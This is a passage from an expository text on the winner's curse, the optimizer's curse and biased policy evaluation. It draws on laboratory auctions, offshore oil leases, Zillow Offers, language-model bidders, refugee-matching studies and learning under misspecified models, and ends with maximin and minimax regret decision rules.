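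Economists call this adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the sellers whose goods are worth less than the price. A large enough gain from trade overcomes it. If the company were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to its owners, the buyer would make money on average from accepted offers and should offer $100.

Over 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money. Practice helped very few people. In a 1987 experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and learned the company's true value after each one. Five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer drifted upwards in the last few rounds.

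### Auctions in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions. A group can therefore underestimate an item's value on average and still have a winner who overpays.

John Kagel and Dan Levin tested whether bidders allow for the number of rivals. They gave each subject an estimate within a known distance of the prize's value, ran first-price auctions, and compared the profits with those of rational bidders. Groups of three to five people earned 65% of the rational profit. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, whereas rational bidders would have made $4.68. Subjects bid more aggressively in larger groups, although they should have bid more cautiously. Kagel, Levin and Ronald Harstad found a similar pattern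 in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

Construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a laboratory experiment by Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin. Builders who overlooked the curse at work would soon go bankrupt, so the experimenters concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb that fitted their own trade but not an abstract auction.

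Long practice in the experiment itself helps bidders avoid the winner's curse. The teaching site EconPort describes research in which the curse was not a serious problem in markets with three to eight experienced bidders, but was still significant with twelve. Some of this improvement may come from selection. Kagel and Levin's subjects had to stop bidding when their money ran out, so the worst overbidders had less chance to become experienced.

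### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, proposed a model of the mistake. A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people will take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. In the company problem, a fully cursed buyer knows that the owners will accept an offer of b with probability b/100, but values the company at $75 whether they accept or not. The buyer therefore expects to make

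(b/100) × (75 − b)

which is highest at b = 37.5. A parameter χ measures the degree of cursedness, from 0 for a rational player to 1 for a fully cursed one. The best offer in the buyer's eyes is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), so a buyer who is only half cursed still offers 30.

Eyster and Rabin found that cursed values of χ fit a broad range of experiments better than the rational value of zero. A model with an adjustable parameter has an advantage in such comparisons, so correctly predicting something unexpected is stronger evidence for it. Cohen and Li (2026) describe such a case in *Cursed Rationalizability*. In 1994, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman changed the range of values in the company problem. If v lies between X and X + R, the rational offer is 2X and the fully cursed offer is 1.25X + 0.375R.

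| Range of v | Rational offer | Fully cursed offer | Offers people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | Too high, and above the cursed offer |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | About right |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | Too low, and below the cursed offer |

In the last case, a cursed buyer offers too little because they do not realise that a higher offer would attract better companies. A desire to win cannot explain this, because a lower offer is less likely to be accepted.

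Auction data also support the model. Christopher Avery and Kagel ran second-price auctions in which the prize was worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and each of two bidders saw one of the numbers. A cursed bidder who sees x adds the average of the other number and bids x + 2.5. A rational bidder bids 2x, because a bidder who only just wins must have a rival with the same number. Inexperienced bidders' bids followed 1.13x + 2.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the cursed formula. Experienced bidders came closer to the rational formula, with bids following 1.34x + 1.99, but were still nearer to the cursed one.

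Cohen and Li point out that an equilibrium assumes players know how others behave on average, which normally takes experience, but the curse is strongest among beginners. They therefore keep the mistaken inference and drop the assumption of accurate beliefs. Their method repeatedly eliminates every action that is not a cursed player's best response to any belief about the remaining actions. When Cohen and Li also assume that players start by treating every action of their opponents as possible, they get essentially the same predictions for both experiments as cursed equilibrium does. The experiments are therefore evidence of the mistaken inference even if the subjects did not know how others would play.

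### The curse without rivals

If the mistake is about what other people's actions reveal, it should disappear when there are no other people. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by replacing the seller with 100 face-down cards numbered 0 to 99. A subject chose a bid and then a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card, the subject paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's value. The best bid was again zero, but average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions, close to the fully cursed bid of 37.5.

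Subjects might overbid out of boredom, since a bid of zero almost never leads to a purchase. To test this, Charness and Levin added 20 to the value of every card, which raised the best bid to 40 and made it profitable. Subjects still bid too high more than four times in five, averaging 63 with brief instructions and 68 with detailed ones.

Charness and Levin also tried a version with only two values, 0 and 99. A bid of 99 then wins 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability. Any bid in between can win only the card worth 0, so it is worse than bidding zero. Even a fully cursed player would bid zero. Subjects bid zero between 30% and 59% of the time, depending on the instructions and on what they had played before, and most of their other bids were at or near 99. When other people saw the same choices as plain lotteries, with the gains, losses and probabilities written out, 39 out of 46 chose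 the equivalent of bidding zero, so most people evidently did not want the gamble when they could see its terms.

Charness and Levin concluded that people struggle with contingent reasoning, or working out what would be true if some future event happened. Before bidding, a bidder has to estimate what the prize is likely to be worth if the bid succeeds. Eyster and Rabin's model describes one way people get this estimate wrong, but they have difficulty with it even when no other people are involved.

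*Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) separated the two explanations with a game about a barrel of apples. The barrel is equally likely to be good, with ten good apples, or bad, with at least one bad apple. Two players each inspect one apple and then accept or reject the barrel, and they earn money for getting a good barrel or avoiding a bad one. The first player has priority, so the second can get the barrel only if the first rejects it. A computer plays first and rejects the barrel only after finding a bad apple, so the second player can only get a bad barrel and should always reject.

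About a third of the subjects did better when they saw the computer's choice before making their own. The rest behaved the same way whether they saw it or not, and were evenly split between those who got it right and those who got it wrong. Louis then let the subjects pay to see the computer's choice, and varied the quality of the computer's information. Those who had done better after seeing the choice understood that it depended on the computer's information, even when they had to imagine the choice. Their earlier mistake was failing to think through the one situation in which their own decision mattered. Only the subjects who got it wrong both times seemed to be cursed, in the sense of not understanding that the computer's choice depended on its information.

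This is evidence against the idea that people simply draw no conclusions from actions they have not observed. Cohen and Li (2022) proposed a similar theory, in which players neglect hypothetical events but learn from observed ones. The proportion of subjects of each type is uncertain, however. Louis fitted statistical models of reasoning to the same data, and these classified a majority of subjects as cursed and between a quarter and a third as failing only at contingent thinking.

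Rivalry may also contribute to overbidding. Van den Bos, Li and colleagues found that people bid almost rationally against a computer but suffered the winner's curse against other people. This result is hard to reconcile with a purely cognitive explanation, and also with Charness and Levin's finding that subjects overbid without any competitors.

### Did the oil companies overpay?

Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret because researchers must reconstruct what each lease earned. In their 1983 study of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases, Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen calculated that 62% of the leases were dry and that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease at a discount rate of 12.5%. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analysed the same sales with a real discount rate of 5% and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the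 companies had made money.

Hendricks and his co-authors also asked how much each of 18 frequent bidders would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have done better by bidding less. The median of the most profitable multiples was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15. But these multiples rely on hindsight, so a company that happened to drill many dry wells would appear to have bid too much even if its bids had been sensible.

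Some companies did allow for the curse. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* compared two offshore sales. In the sale where the value of the tracts was very uncertain, individual companies bid less on tracts that attracted more bidders. The study found no such pattern in the other sale, where companies had bid before and already owned related tracts. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) point out in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that fear of the curse can also keep companies from bidding at all, so that worthwhile sales do not happen.

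### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 using its own price forecasts. Its Zillow Offers business made cash offers to homeowners, then renovated and resold the houses it bought. On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. In its third-quarter shareholder letter, Zillow reported a $304 million write-down on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and predicted at least $240 million in further losses the next quarter.

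Zillow blamed its forecasts. It had to predict prices several months ahead, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said this had proved far harder than expected. If a forecast misses a citywide slowdown, the buyer overpays for every house it buys there, whether or not the sellers know something it doesn't.

Adverse selection occurs with each house because owners know about problems such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours. They can also compare an automated offer with a local agent's opinion or an offer from a rival such as Opendoor, and they accept generous offers and refuse low ones. In *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020), Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that companies making automated offers earned a spread of about 5% and kept to places where houses sell quickly and algorithms price them accurately. In their model, the business is profitable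 only for such houses. With such a small spread, overvaluing the purchased houses by a few per cent would eliminate the profit.

Management choices increased the damage. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives who wanted to catch up with Opendoor had approved offers well above the values estimated by the company's algorithm and analysts. If so, some of the overpayment was deliberate and would have occurred even with perfect forecasts.

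Opendoor bought more houses than Zillow that quarter and kept operating, which suggests that market conditions alone did not cause Zillow Offers to fail. But Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates rose sharply, so a market-wide forecast error can also cause very large losses.

The published figures do not show how much of Zillow's loss came from each cause. Sale prices for the houses it failed to buy would help separate the causes, since many of those owners later sold to someone else. If those houses also sold for less than Zillow had forecast, its forecasts were too high in general. If they sold for at least the forecast price, while the houses Zillow bought sold for less, the loss came from adverse selection.

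### Language-model bidders

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models in simulated auctions, each bidding against copies of itself. In sealed-bid auctions where bidders knew what the prize was worth to them, GPT-5-mini's errors were below 1.4% of the theoretical bid. In common-value auctions, its errors rose to 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. The other four models did worse.

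With GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of bidders:

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Losses grew with the number of rivals, as they did for Kagel and Levin's subjects, but neglect of rivals may not be the main reason. In the study's standard common-value setting, the instructions told bidders that the prize was worth between 20 and 29 and that each bidder's signal could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. Any signal between 9 and 40 is equally likely under every possible value, so it carries no information by itself, and a bidder who receives one should still value the prize at 24.5 on average. If the runs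 in the table used this setting, the winners among seven bidders paid about 30 on average, which is more than the prize could be worth. A bidder could avoid that mistake without thinking about rivals. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

Specialised software can calculate good bids when the auction is simple enough. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) compared nine methods of finding strategies for company takeovers, including auctions with a winner's curse. When a computer could list every situation a bidder might face, exact methods were faster than learning algorithms and produced strategies that were harder for a clever opponent to exploit. The study also calculated when a bidder should stop paying to investigate the target. Each investigation gives the bidder another private signal, which makes its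 estimate more accurate. But each signal also multiplies the number of possible strategies, until exact methods become impractical.

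## Why data and experience can fail to expose a wrong estimate

Most of the buyers in the company experiment learned nothing from twenty rounds of feedback. Firms and software with far more data can also keep using wrong estimates for years. Sometimes they test an estimate in a way that repeats its errors, and often their own choices determine which data they collect.

### Testing a policy with the model that chose it

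Bastani and colleagues found 53 papers that relied on model-based evaluation, in which a model predicts how much a policy will gain. Of these, 35 evaluated the policy with the exact model that had chosen it. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, and none of those intervals accounted for the search that had produced the policy.

Authors who defend the method usually make some combination of four arguments. The first is that the model predicts accurately and gives stable results on different samples. The second is that past treatment was random, so the people who received each treatment were comparable. The third is that the family of models is flexible enough to include the truth. The fourth is that the analyst chose the policy with one part of the data and trained a separate evaluation model on another.

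Splitting the data stops the evaluation model from repeating the first model's chance errors, but the estimated gain can still be wrong. It is right on average if the evaluation model's own errors average zero for every kind of person and treatment. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which the errors do not average zero, although the model passes the usual tests.

Suppose a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, reaching 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data from a trial that assigned doses between 0 and 1 at random, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit. It predicts a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1, so a plug-in optimiser chooses that dose and gets no benefit. An evaluation model trained on fresh data would be the same line and would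 confirm the prediction. Unlike the drug trial described earlier, this trial covered every dose. The line is badly wrong in only 1% of the range, which hardly affects its average accuracy, but the optimiser chooses a dose in that 1%.

The other example uses a model that can represent the truth. Refugees go to city A or city B, and a refugee with trait x has an outcome of bx in either city. The trait averages zero, and nearly all past refugees went to B. The model has one term for the trait and another for any extra effect the trait has in B. The data can barely distinguish these terms because so few refugees went to A. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty leads the model to give each term half the effect, because (b/2)² + (b/2)² is half of b².

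The model then correctly predicts bx in city B but wrongly predicts bx/2 in city A. A refugee with x = −2 therefore appears to do better in A by b. Sending everyone with a negative x to A appears to produce an average gain of about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. A new sample with the same imbalance leads to the same even split, so an evaluation model trained independently on that sample makes the same error. The error would vanish if enough refugees had gone to A, but the model's accuracy on past placements does not show how many would be enough.

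### A simulation in which no policy could help

In 2018 and 2021, two research teams proposed software that would send refugees to the places where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. Using model-based evaluations, the teams estimated that this would increase employment by between 22% and 75%. Bastani and colleagues tested the method on simulated refugees who resembled those in the 2018 study's American data.

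Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a score for the location. If two refugees swap locations, one gains exactly what the other loses, so every assignment that fills the same places gives the same expected employment rate.

The researchers trained three types of model on 33,000 refugees and used them to assign another 1,000 among 43 locations. With boosted decision trees, the type used in the 2018 study, model-based evaluation estimated a gain of about 60%. The other two types produced smaller false gains, although they did worse than the boosted trees in some other versions of the simulation. The 2021 team had also checked its policy with models refitted to random resamples of its data. In the simulation, this check removed most of the false gain for one type of model and none for another.

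The simulation shows that a large model-based gain is weak evidence that refugee matching works, because the method can estimate a large gain even when none is possible. It does not show that refugee matching fails.

### Inverse probability weighting

Analysts can avoid predicting unobserved outcomes by using only the people whose actual treatment matches the one the new policy would assign. Inverse probability weighting does this and gives more weight to people whose treatment was less likely.

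Suppose an agency placed 200 refugees by lottery, each with an 80% chance of going to city A and a 20% chance of going to city B. Half of them speak English. A proposed policy would send the English speakers to A and everyone else to B.

| Group | Already placed as the policy would place them | Found work | Weight | Estimated number employed under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 English speakers | 80, in A | 40 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |
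| 100 others | 20, in B | 8 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 40 |

The estimate is 90 out of 200, or 45%. If 82 of the 200 (41%) actually found work, the policy's estimated gain is 4 percentage points. A simple count of the matching refugees would give 48 out of 100, which is too high because English speakers are overrepresented among them.

The estimate is right on average if the analyst knows the probabilities and every placement in the policy had some chance of occurring. The analyst must also choose the policy without using the outcomes later used to evaluate it. Otherwise, the estimate is subject to the ordinary optimizer's curse.

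The drawback is high variance, because each of the eight employed refugees in city B counts as five people. If two of them had failed to find work, which could easily happen by chance, both the estimate and the actual rate would have been 40%, and the gain would have disappeared. The problem gets worse with more options. With 43 locations of equal size, the policy would match the actual placement of only about 23 refugees in every 1,000. In Bastani and colleagues' simulation, the weighted estimates were correct on average but varied too much to be very useful for judging a policy.

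Augmented inverse probability weighting reduces the variance by starting from a model's predictions and correcting them with the matching cases. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of the 100 refugees who do not speak English would find work in city B. It predicted 12 jobs for the 20 who went there, but they found 8. Multiplying the error of −4 by the weight of 5 gives −20, which lowers the estimate from 60 to 40. This correction keeps the result unbiased even when the model is bad. A good model makes the result more precise because the weights then apply only to small errors.

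Bastani and colleagues consider a moderate amount of data the most dangerous. Thirty thousand records are enough to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but too few for a precise model-free estimate when there are dozens of options. The analyst then has a precise but biased estimate of a large gain, and an unbiased estimate too imprecise to show that the first is wrong.

### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

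Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee-matching teams. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded with model-free estimates based on the records of an American resettlement agency. They evaluated the assignments from the 2018 study and a new set for refugees who arrived in 2016. The actual employment rate was about 34% in both cases. These are some of their estimated gains, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

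| Data | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 study, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016 arrivals, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

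The model-free estimates are sometimes above and sometimes below the model-based ones, so there is no sign that the original evaluation was consistently too optimistic. But the model-free estimates are imprecise. Bansak and colleagues ran ten versions of the analysis, and in four of them the interval from plain weighting included zero. The versions also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations would be. Finally, the agency did not hold a formal lottery. The researchers treat its placements as effectively random, based on statistical checks and conversations with its staff.

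Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation, which pulls their models' predictions towards the average, may have protected their original estimates. The models may have detected which refugees suit which places but underestimated how much the match matters. In Bastani and colleagues' two-city example, regularisation instead made matching appear beneficial when it was not. Regularisation can therefore bias an evaluation in either direction, so analysts cannot assume that a regularised model gives a conservative estimate of the gain.

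A randomised trial of the policy is better evidence, because it compares what happens with and without the policy. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes the first such trial of refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned each eligible case a recommendation from either an algorithm or its usual procedure. The algorithm improved employment, which supports the idea of matching more strongly than any analysis of old placements could. The trial does not establish how large the gain would be in America, where the labour market is different and agencies do not have to follow Switzerland's quotas for distributing nationalities among its cantons.

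### Where simpler corrections work

Splitting the data fails when a model has to predict how each kind of person would respond to each treatment. A company does not need such a model if it tests three versions of a web page and plans to show everyone the best one. In a randomised experiment, the average result for each version is unbiased, so the only problem is that a version may win by luck.

Two methods are commonly used to correct overestimates of the winner's value. Cross-fitting picks the winner with one part of the data, estimates its value with another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. A bootstrap correction subtracts the typical overestimate found in artificial samples. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of two-version experiments, cross-fitting had the least bias unless the difference between versions was large. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations of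 individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate did best because the winner was rarely determined by luck.

The uncorrected averages were best throughout for choosing a version, since they use all the data. Corrections also make estimates noisier, so a company that replaces its current page only if confident of an improvement may reject a better page because it corrected the estimate.

Simple corrections can also work for complicated decisions if past data show what every option would have earned. An investor who knows last year's share returns can calculate what any portfolio would have earned, including those nobody held, provided their own trades would not have moved prices. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derived a formula that approximates the optimistic bias in such problems so that an analyst can subtract it.

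In a test on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate was too optimistic. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly optimises on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, was too pessimistic because each portfolio was based on less data. The formula's corrected estimate was close enough to the truth to identify the best setting for the optimiser. Unlike cross-validation, however, the formula requires an explicit mathematical description of the costs and the decision rule.

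These corrections improve the estimate of a policy's value, but they do not help an analyst find a policy whose value is easier to establish. Bastani and colleagues proposed inference-aware policy optimisation for this purpose. The analyst chooses a trade-off between a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. The analyst then evaluates the resulting policy on separate data by inverse probability weighting.

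The policy with the highest expected z-score stays fairly close to past practice and assigns treatments by probability. For example, it might raise a patient's chance of receiving a drug from 50% to 70% instead of 100%. Shrinking every change by the same proportion would not raise the z-score, because the gain and its standard error would shrink together. The method instead makes larger changes for people who seem to benefit more and whose outcomes vary less. It uses a model to identify those people, but the separate evaluation is valid even if the model is wrong. However, a policy with a smaller but more certain gain may miss larger benefits.

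### Options that nobody tries again

Agents who evaluate options by trying them face a different problem, because they usually stop trying the ones that disappoint them. Suppose a new restaurant's meals are equally likely to be worth 6 or 14 to a diner, an average of 10, while the diner's usual restaurant is reliably worth 9. A diner whose first meal is worth 14 will return and gradually learn that the average is 10, but one whose first meal is worth 6 will go back to the usual restaurant and continue to believe that the new one is worth 6. Half the diners end up with an estimate of 10 and half with an estimate of 6, so the average estimate is 8, which is too low. The second group also loses an average of 1 on every future meal.

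When an agent underestimates an option and abandons it, the error lasts because the agent gets no further experience of that option. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. It complements the optimizer's curse, in which an agent's estimate of the option it has just chosen tends to be too high. Experience will correct that overestimate if the agent keeps choosing the option.

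Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect does not require complete avoidance. A firm that has had bad experiences with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them, but fewer than before. Suppose an agent observes k results from an option worth zero on average. It then observes h more if their average is positive and only l more if it is negative. If single results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of all the results has an expected value of

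−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

Suppose agents try an option whose results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, or once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of agents end up with a negative average, because new results dilute a good start more than a bad one. An initial average of +1 shrinks to 2/12, or about 0.17, if the next ten results average zero, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more result of zero.

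The direction of the bias depends on what prompts further investigation. A doctor who repeats only the worrying tests and averages the results will tend to be too optimistic, because averaging is likely to shrink the errors that made results look worse than they should, while the errors that made results look better go unchecked.

Bayesian agents account for the number of results behind an average, and their beliefs are right on average across all the options they might face. But Denrell proved that most of them still end up with a belief below the prior mean. In an example with the same sampling rule, options were equally likely to be good or bad, and the noise in each result had five times the variance of the options' true values. About 58% of Bayesian agents ended with negative beliefs. These pessimists had seen less evidence than the optimists, so their beliefs were less extreme. Most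 people who have experience of something can therefore have a low opinion of it without any of them having reasoned badly.

The remedy is to keep trying options that look inferior, but this means accepting an expected loss now. The disappointed diner expects to lose 3 by returning to the new restaurant, but would gain 1 on average. Whether another visit is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the diner is and how many future meals the information could improve. A company that makes thousands of similar decisions can spread the expected loss across them by choosing at random in a small proportion of cases. Random choice also provides the known probabilities required for inverse probability weighting. A company that always follows its model's recommendation will have no cases with which to evaluate a different recommendation.

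### Wrong beliefs that experience confirms

The diner who never returns is an example of self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe as a result contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 under another name, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed it independently in 1993.

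Experimenting can break a self-confirming equilibrium, because one good meal might change the diner's mind. It may not help agents whose models are misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proposed a concept that covers them. Each agent has a set of possible models, none of which may be true. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold:

- The agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs.
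- The agent believes only in the models that best fit the results of those actions.

Esponda and Pouzo measure a model's fit by the KL divergence between the true distribution of results and the model's prediction, averaged over the actions the agent takes. The best-fitting model can therefore be badly wrong about actions the agent rarely takes. They prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

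In one of their examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in more revenue on average, 68 rather than 20. The monopolist correctly believes that average sales are a − b × price, but is certain that a is at most 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside those ranges.

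If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting values are a = 40 and b = 3. These match the average sales of 34 exactly, but they predict sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist wants to charge 10. If it always does that, it sells 2, and every model that fits this result predicts that charging 2 would earn more. Neither price is stable, and in the only equilibrium the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Under those beliefs both prices earn 66.7, so it sees no reason to stop charging 10 occasionally.

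The monopolist's error costs it about 2% of its revenue, and a simple test could expose it. The model predicts average sales of 6.7 at the high price, but the monopolist sells 2. The monopolist misses the error because it only compares its models with each other and never checks whether the best one fits the data well enough.

Some misspecified models would pass that test as well. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker thinks a progressive income tax is flat. Suppose the average tax rate rises in proportion to income and is 20% at $80,000, which makes the rate on the last dollar 40%. Suppose also that the worker values the effort of earning an extra dollar at 80 cents when earning $80,000, and at proportionately less at lower incomes. A worker earning $80,000 pays $16,000 in tax, concludes that the rate is 20%, and expects to keep 80 cents of any extra dollar. This is just enough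 to make up for the effort, so the worker stays at $80,000, and next year's tax bill is again 20% of income, as expected. The worker would do better to earn about $66,700, where the tax on the last dollar is a third and the worker values the effort at 67 cents. If income varies a little from year to year, the average rate will vary too, but the worker believes the tax is flat and attributes this to chance.

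A different wrong model does no harm here. If the worker assumes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant percentage of income, they will learn the correct rate on an extra dollar near their current income from small variations in income. They then make the best choice, even though they are wrong about the tax at much higher or lower incomes. Misspecification causes regret when it distorts the comparison between the chosen action and its alternatives. A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this happens.

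Selection can also produce convincing evidence for a false theory. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, though neither affects the student. Students tend to do better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one. An instructor who does not know about regression to the mean will conclude that criticism helps and praise harms, and will start to criticise some above-average performances too. On average, students still do better than last time after criticism and worse than last time after praise, so the instructor keeps believing the false theory.

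The same framework includes Eyster and Rabin's fully cursed buyer, who assumes that the seller's asking price and the value of the goods are independent. Even with complete records of both, this buyer therefore learns only the average of each, and not that low asking prices go with low values. This may be one reason so few of the business students learned from their twenty rounds.

All these agents are certain that one of their models is true. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who fear that none is. They treat their beliefs about other players as approximations, and prefer actions that would still do reasonably well if those beliefs were somewhat wrong. More informative feedback reduces the number of actions that can persist in equilibrium, but greater caution has no consistent effect.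 It can entrench a habit, because players who observe their own payoffs know what a familiar action yields and may be afraid to try anything else. It can also make players abandon sensible behaviour. Formenti shows that some ordinary equilibria, in which everyone's beliefs are correct, stop being equilibria when players do not trust those beliefs.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the agent's actions have determined which facts it sees, but they can also change the facts. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this performative prediction. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate is 4% plus 0.6 times the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 10%, then 10% of borrowers default, and the forecast looks perfect. If the bank had predicted 5%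 and set a lower interest rate to match, only 7% would have defaulted.

Perdomo and his co-authors call a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. The two can differ considerably, and ordinary retraining is a search for the stable one.

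A monetary policy example that Esponda and Pouzo take from the economist Thomas Sargent shows how retraining can lead an agent to a stable but bad policy. Suppose unemployment averages 5%, and each percentage point of inflation above what the public expected lowers unemployment by half a point. The public correctly anticipates the government's policy, so only random shocks surprise it. The government does not know that the public's expectations matter, and wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment.

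If inflation has averaged zero, the government estimates from the random shocks that unemployment equals 5 minus half of inflation. It therefore aims for 2% inflation and expects 4% unemployment. The public anticipates the inflation, so unemployment stays at 5%. From the new data, the government estimates that unemployment equals 6 minus half of inflation, and it raises its target to 2.4%. The next estimate raises the target to 2.48%, and the process converges on 2.5%. At that point the government correctly forecasts 5% unemployment, but zero inflation would have produced the same unemployment.

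Retraining converges in this case because each change in policy shifts the data by only a limited amount. If the data respond too strongly, successive models can overshoot and never converge. When retraining does converge, the forecasts become more accurate, so the agent cannot tell from their accuracy that it has reached a bad policy.

A comparison across policies would expose the mistake. Unemployment averaged 5% at inflation rates of zero, 2% and 2.4%, so a government that kept all its records could see that inflation was not reducing unemployment. A government may reasonably use only recent data because the economy has changed, but it then discards the evidence it needs. The bank can learn how its interest rates affect default by varying them at random among similar borrowers, provided each borrower responds only to their own rate. If the public responds to the policy as a whole, as it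 does to inflation, the government has to try different policies at different times or in different places, which gives it far fewer cases to learn from.

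## Decision rules for agents who distrust their estimates

An agent usually needs a record of similar estimates to shrink a new one correctly. A firm entering a market that nobody has served, or a government facing a new disease, may not have one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for agents in this position. Each rule replaces the missing probability with something else, such as a range of possible values or a minimum acceptable result, and the agent then has to decide what to base it on.

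### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe act worth exactly 5 and a risky act estimated to be worth 10. The agent knows that the risky act's true value lies between −2 and 15, but has no probabilities it trusts for the values in that range. A plug-in optimiser treats the estimate as the true value, so it takes the risky act.

Under maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the agent judges each act by its worst possible value. The safe act's worst value is 5 and the risky act's is −2, so the agent takes the safe act. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, has the agent find the largest regret each act could cause and pick the act for which this is smallest:

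| Act | Regret if the risky act is worth −2 | Regret if it is worth 15 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The agent therefore takes the risky act, as the plug-in optimiser does, but for a different reason. Both rules use only the ends of the range, not the estimate of 10, and the agent may be no surer of those ends than of the estimate.

Maximin can be far too cautious. If the risky act were worth between 4.9 and 1,000, an agent following maximin would still take the safe act, giving up a possible gain of 995 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Minimax regret avoids this, but its choice depends on the highest value in the range. If the risky act were worth at most 11 instead of 15, the safe act's largest regret would be 6 and the agent would switch to the safe act.

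With one safe and one risky act, minimax regret amounts to comparing the safe value with the midpoint of the range, here 6.5. An agent who follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, and so treats every value in the range as equally likely, would make the same comparison. Sniedovich describes this principle and maximin as the two classical principles for decisions under severe uncertainty.

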